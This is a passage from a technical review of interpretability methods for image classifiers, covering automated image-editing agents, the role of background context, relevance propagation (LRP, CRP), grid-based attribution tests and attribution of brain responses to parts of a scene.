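Researchers can test a single unit in the same way, but planning the edits takes time. MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model that accepts images to plan them. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents a successor, SAIA, which works with newer language models and can reuse results from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* uses a version of MAIA to name units and features.

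The agent first looks at the photographs that activate the unit most and proposes an explanation. It then writes a short program that instructs an image editor to make a change, such as "replace the river with dry grass", and runs the edited image through the network. The program returns the unit's activation and a map of where the unit is active. The agent revises its explanation and tries again, and *AnyBottle* requires a conclusion after 25 rounds.

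Suppose a unit's activation is 8 for an image of a tiger beside a river. The activation falls to 3 when grass replaces the river, but only to 7 when a deer replaces the tiger. The agent should conclude that the unit responds mainly to the river. If the unit depended on both objects, either edit would lower the activation sharply.

These results depend on the quality of the edits. An editor that follows written instructions may also change the tiger's pose or the light on its fur, and those changes could also explain the fall from 8 to 3. A researcher can check for them by comparing the tiger's pixels before and after the edit. The agent also chooses its own experiments, and *AnyBottle* instructs it to stop when it is confident, so it may stop after a few edits that happen to fit its first guess. Repeating the decisive edit on photographs that the agent hasn't seen would be a fairer test of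 its explanation.

### Is the context a confound or part of the code?

Lee and Vijayan treat the surroundings as a confound. The opposing view is that a network may use the surroundings as part of its code for "tiger", so isolated tigers would produce a code that the network doesn't normally use.

*Classifying a specific image region using convolutional nets with an ROI mask* (Eppel, 2018) provides evidence that context matters for recognition. Eppel had a ResNet-50 name one object in a COCO photograph. In one version, he blacked out everything outside the object's outline. In another, he gave the network the whole photograph, with the outline as a second input to mark the object.

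| Size of the object in pixels | Background kept | Background blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 68% | 45% |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 85% | 76% |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 88% | 82% |
| All sizes | 83% | 70% |

Removing the background from the first layer's feature maps instead of the photograph gave 72 percent overall. Eppel appears to have trained each version on its own kind of input. If so, the unfamiliar blank area that caused errors in Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50 can't explain the gap, most of which probably comes from the lost context.

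This supports keeping the background when the aim is to name a small object. It doesn't show that the background is part of the network's code for the object, since the network could represent the object and its surroundings separately and combine them only at the end. Eppel's best network also received input indicating which object to name, unlike an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

*Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) describes a way to test what the surroundings contribute by themselves. The researchers cut a patch from each corner and the centre of a photograph, give each patch the photograph's label, and compare the network's accuracy on the patches with chance. If a network often answers "tiger" for corners that contain only water and reeds, it must have learned something from the surroundings. The test works only if no part of the tiger reaches into the corner.

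But context doesn't always help. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) used the spurious features from *Salient ImageNet* to rank each class's photographs by how strongly those features are present. For example, otters in water rank near the top of their class, and otters on land near the bottom. They then compared the accuracy of 89 networks on each class's ten highest-ranked validation photographs with their accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked.

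All the networks were 10 to 30 percent less accurate on the bottom photographs. But in 15.7 percent of the classes, the usual surroundings reduced accuracy. The most striking example is "car wheel", for which accuracy was 54.2 percent lower on the photographs at the top of the ranking. Those photographs show the body of the car, which is also evidence for several classes of car. In the five classes where the surroundings reduced accuracy the most, 80 percent of the photographs near the top contained objects from several classes, compared with 8 percent near the bottom.

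For these photographs, Wang and colleagues propose core-cropping. They average the activation maps of the features that people marked as part of the object, keep only the most active pixels, and draw a box around them. They enlarge the box by 20 percent and extend its shorter side to make it square. In their examples, this cuts away the competing object. They don't measure how much cropping improves accuracy, and they warn that the maps may be unreliable for photographs that activate the object's features only weakly.

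Applying core-cropping to all classes could help test the two views. Cropping should improve the network's answers for "car wheel", where the surroundings interfere with recognising the object, and worsen them for "otter", where the surroundings help. If the network still recognised otters in tight crops, it would have a usable code for the animal without the water, even if it normally used the water too. A failure would be harder to interpret, because cropping also changes the animal's size.

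In another experiment, Wang and colleagues retrained only the final layer of five networks, using the 100 training photographs per class with the weakest spurious features. The accuracy gap between photographs with and without the usual surroundings fell below 5 percent, while overall accuracy dropped by 1 to 3 percent. The layers below hadn't changed, so much of the dependence on context must come from how the final layer weighs their features. Some of the gap may have closed because the networks got worse at recognizing otters in water, but the result fits the idea that these networks represent the otter and the water separately and use both to classify a photograph as an otter.

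## Relevance propagation: separating objects by their effect on the class score

If a network represents the tiger and the river in separate units and combines them only in its final layer, a researcher can leave the photograph whole and tell the two apart by how much each adds to the score for "tiger". Suppose a tiger unit has an activation of 4 and a weight of 1.0 towards that score, and a river unit has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.1. A unit's contribution is its activation times its weight, so the tiger unit contributes 4.0 and the river unit contributes 0.5, even though the river unit is more active.

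In the final layer, this contribution of 4.0 is exactly how much the "tiger" score drops when the tiger unit is set to zero. But it measures the unit's effect on only one class. If the unit also adds 4.0 to the "leopard" score, it doesn't help the network choose between the two animals, even though its contribution to "tiger" is still 4.0.

### Passing the score backwards

Units in earlier layers affect the score through many later units, so their contributions are harder to calculate. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) estimates them by starting from one class's score and dividing it among the units of each layer in turn, down to the pixels. The part of the score that a unit receives is called its relevance. The basic rule is

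R(i ← j) = R(j) × a(i)w(i, j) / Σₖ a(k)w(k, j)

Here R(j) is the relevance of unit j, a(i) is the activation of unit i in the layer below, and w(i, j) is the weight between them. The sum covers the units that feed unit j, so each unit's share of R(j) is proportional to its contribution. If a unit feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of its shares. In a convolutional layer, the rule applies to each position of a feature map separately, and a channel's relevance is the sum over its positions. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

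Suppose the tiger unit takes three quarters of its input from the stripes and the rest from some reeds, while the river unit takes 40 percent from the reeds and 60 percent from the water. The score of 4.5 then divides as follows:

| Source | Through the tiger unit | Through the river unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Reeds | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Water | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
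| All | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Ordinary LRP gives only the last column, as a heatmap over the photograph. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows how to get the other two columns. The method, CRP, sets the relevance of all units in the chosen layer except the selected one to zero, then continues propagating relevance towards the input. The heatmap therefore shows only where the selected unit's contribution came from. Starting from the score for "jeep" instead of "tiger" gives a separate set of heatmaps for a second object in the same photograph.

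The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If a unit receives 10 from one source and −9 from another, the rule assigns them 10 times and −9 times the unit's relevance. Researchers therefore modify the rule. In VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues count only the positive inputs in the convolutional layers. This keeps the maps stable, but it hides any way the river lowers the tiger unit's activation within those layers.

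### Active units that hardly matter

Researchers usually identify what a unit detects from the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images in which the unit has the most relevance. The two choices can differ a lot. Across the positions of one channel in a ResNet, the correlation between average activation and average relevance was only 0.111. For one strongly active position, it was 0.547 across images.

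One channel in VGG-16, for example, responds to cars and to coarse patterns. Of the ten classes that activated it most on average, eight were cars or other vehicles and two were bananas and artichokes. It had the most relevance for the alligator, limousine and crocodile classes. In one alligator photograph it was the second most relevant channel in its layer, with 5.1 percent of the relevance. In the ambulance photograph that activated it most, it ranked 27th, with 0.8 percent. Someone who saw only the most activating images would associate the channel with brightly coloured cars and miss that the network uses it for reptile scales.

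Choosing images by relevance also makes the result depend less on how the researcher reduces a feature map to one number. For another channel, the images with the highest single activation mostly showed dogs' legs with long fur. The images with the highest summed activation showed sea scenes, as did both sets chosen by relevance. The channel was most relevant for classes such as "reef coral" and "scuba diver".

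Several units can also be active on the same object and affect the score in opposite ways. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that all responded to buttons and keys. On a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons counted towards "remote control", and one for keyboard layouts counted against it. On a laptop, the signs of these contributions were almost reversed. Network Dissection, which measures overlap with labelled pixels, could not reveal this difference because all of these channels are active on the buttons.

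Relevance can also reveal a confounding object that nobody thought to label. In a photograph of a safe, the heatmap highlighted a band across the middle, which contained a faint watermark. One of the channels behind this generally responds to thin white lines, but the images in which it was most relevant mostly showed lettering. The same channel was relevant for "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener", whose photographs often carry similar watermarks. When the researchers switched off the 20 most relevant channels in the band one after another, the network became less confident but didn't need them to get the right answer. Removing such channels permanently could do harm, because the network also uses the white-line channel to recognise a puma's whiskers.

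To test whether CRP helps people notice a confound, Achtibat and colleagues trained one network to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it. They showed explanations to 125 people, 25 for each of five methods, and asked whether the border had influenced the network's answer. People who saw CRP maps with example images were right 80.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for Grad-CAM, the best of the other methods, and 56.6 percent for ordinary LRP. Guessing would give 50 percent. CRP had an advantage in this comparison because its explanations also included a written label for each channel, which MILAN suggested and the researchers sometimes refined. A label that mentions a border or an edge could reveal the correct response. The study therefore supports the combination of maps, examples and labels, but it can't show how much the maps contributed.

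### Paths through two layers

CRP usually follows one channel at a time. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) defines relevance for any set of units, including sets that span several layers. The definition is based on walks, which are paths from the input to the output that pass through one unit in each layer. The relevance of all walks is scaled to add up to 1, and the relevance of a set of units is the total relevance of the walks that pass through it. In the table above, the walks from the stripes through the tiger unit have a relevance of 3.0/4.5, or 0.67. Ordinary LRP is the special case that fixes the input and output, and CRP is the special case that also fixes one inner layer.

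Xiong and colleagues also applied this framework to clusters of activation vectors, from which Lee and Vijayan built their symbols. Without drawing a box around the object, they grouped the vectors from an early block and a late block of VGG-16 into eight clusters per block, then ranked each pairing of an early cluster with a late one by the relevance that passed through both.

| Rank of the pair | Photograph of goldfish | Photograph of a tench |
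|---|---|---|
| 1 | Body of one fish | Body of the fish |
| 2 | Background | Body of the fish |
| 3 | Body of the other fish | Grass or edge of the net |
| 4 | Background | Grass or edge of the net |
| 5 | Tail and fins of one fish | Grass or edge of the net |

The goldfish result is encouraging because the method separated two objects of the same class, which a class label cannot do. But two of the five most relevant pairs for the goldfish and three of the five for the tench lay on the surroundings, such as grass and net, so a researcher could not treat all five as the code for the fish.

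These are two selected photographs, but Xiong and colleagues also tested the rankings on 100 random ones. They measured how much the score depends on two clusters acting together:

joint effect = f − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(without both)

where f is the score for the class. If the score is 10 with everything present, 7 without A, 6 without B and 5 without both, the joint effect is 2. Relevance had a correlation of 0.40 with this effect, compared with 0.34 for removing both clusters at once, 0.33 for adding up their ordinary LRP values and 0.16 for activation. For pairs of single channels, the figures were 0.53 for the new method and at most 0.04 for the others. The alternatives weren't designed to measure joint effects, so the comparison is easy to win, and a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only about 16 percent of the variation.

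### When the network uses the river

If the river unit's weight towards "tiger" were 1.0 instead of 0.1, its contribution would be 5.0, and it would rank above the tiger unit in relevance. That ranking would correctly explain why the network predicted "tiger", but it wouldn't isolate the animal. Relevance can filter out a river that has little effect on the class score, but not one that raises it substantially.

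In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a cat and a dog as "tabby cat". The most relevant channel in a late layer responded to cat-like features and had 5.8 percent of the relevance. The flowers at the bottom received a small amount. The most relevant channels in that region responded to flowerpots and pasture, with 6.1 and 5.4 percent of the region's relevance. Both channels raised the score for "tabby cat" even though they are unrelated to cats.

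CRP allows the relevance of each unit to be added up over any part of the picture, so a researcher who has an outline of the tiger can count only the relevance inside it. In the example with the reeds, this would leave only the 3.0 from the stripes, excluding both the tree, which had no effect on the score, and the water, which did.

Units that respond to combinations are still a problem. In the earlier example of a unit with activation 8 for a cow on grass and 0 for either alone, LRP would typically divide the 8 between the cow and the grass. Cutting the relevance map along the cow's outline would then leave some relevance for the cow, although the cow alone doesn't activate the unit.

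### Several photographs in a grid

A heatmap can also simply be wrong. To check whether heatmaps pick out the right object, researchers join photographs of different classes into one picture. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) describes a test of this kind called GridPG. It uses photographs that the network classifies confidently on their own, and each class appears at most once. For each class, the score is

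score = positive relevance in the cell of that class / positive relevance in the whole grid

If a heatmap for "tiger" puts 60 units of positive relevance on the tiger's cell and 40 on the other three, it scores 0.6. A map with all its positive relevance on the tiger's cell scores 1, and one that spreads it evenly scores 0.25 on a 2×2 grid or about 0.11 on a 3×3 grid.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) applied GridPG and two related tests to attribution methods that work backwards through the network, use activations, or alter the input. On CIFAR10, a collection of small images, all the methods performed much as they had on ImageNet and generally did worse on the larger grids. Some of that drop is expected, because a map that puts twice an even share of its attribution in the correct cell scores 0.5 on the smaller grid but only 0.22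 on the larger one.

A heatmap can score low and still be accurate, because the other cells can affect the class score. In one grid, two of the four photographs showed dogs of different breeds. The network classified each correctly on its own, but in the grid, the features of one dog influenced the class score for the other. A heatmap that highlights both dogs describes the network accurately but gets a lower score. The test is conclusive only if the network's design prevents the other cells from influencing the class score, because any relevance outside the right cell is then an error.

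A high score on a grid of unrelated photographs is also only limited evidence that the method can separate a tiger from the river beside it. In an ordinary photograph, the network often treats one object as evidence for another, which it is less likely to do with unrelated photographs.

### Attributing brain activity to parts of a scene

The same approach works for brain data if a model can predict the response of a neuron or a small volume of tissue. The researcher traces that predicted response, instead of a class score, back to the picture. *Interpreting distributed population codes with feature-accentuated visual encoding models* (Prince, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024) did this with brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. It used feature accentuation, which creates a new version of a picture that emphasises the features driving the response.

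In everyday pictures of people, brain areas that respond most strongly to faces and areas that respond most strongly to scenes were both moderately active. Within the same picture, feature accentuation attributed the face areas' activity to the people and the scene areas' activity to their surroundings. The tiger photograph requires this kind of separation, but Prince and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and give no error rates. The areas' preferences were already known, so the result is more a check on the method than a discovery about the brain.

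Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, asked why neurons that prefer bodies sometimes respond to objects. They recorded from two body-preferring regions in macaques and trained a model to predict the responses to 475 pictures of a computer-generated monkey. The model multiplies features from a ResNet-50 by learned weights. It was trained on no objects, but its predictions for them correlated significantly with the recorded responses at 93.7 percent of recording sites in one region and 95.3 percent in the other. The neurons therefore respond at least partly to features that bodies and objects share.

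To show these features, Lappe and colleagues pair an object that strongly activates a site with the most similar body picture. They weight each feature by

a_body × a_object × w²

where the first two terms are the feature's activations in the two pictures and w is its weight in the model of that site. A feature with activations of 3 and 2 and a weight of 1 gets 6, while one with activations of 5 and 0 gets nothing, however strong it is in the first picture. After scaling these weights, they trace the features back to the pixels of both pictures using gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel changes a feature. They also smooth the maps, a step that had substantially improved gradient-based heatmaps in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*.

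The maps often linked a long, thin part of an object to an arm or a leg. One object appeared for two sites, with one part matched to a leg and another to a torso. For some objects that strongly activated a site, the method found no shared features and the maps stayed faint. Lappe and colleagues mostly chose examples from sites where the model predicted responses to objects fairly well, so the maps may be less informative for other sites.

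Every picture in this experiment showed one object on a grey background, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can separate neighbouring objects. Lappe and colleagues point out that the method also works for units in artificial networks, so it could help with the supposed bus detectors that Gale and colleagues tested. If one of these units is strongly active for a photograph labelled "traffic light", comparing the photograph with one of a bus could show whether the activity comes from an unlabelled bus in the street or from something that buses and traffic lights share.
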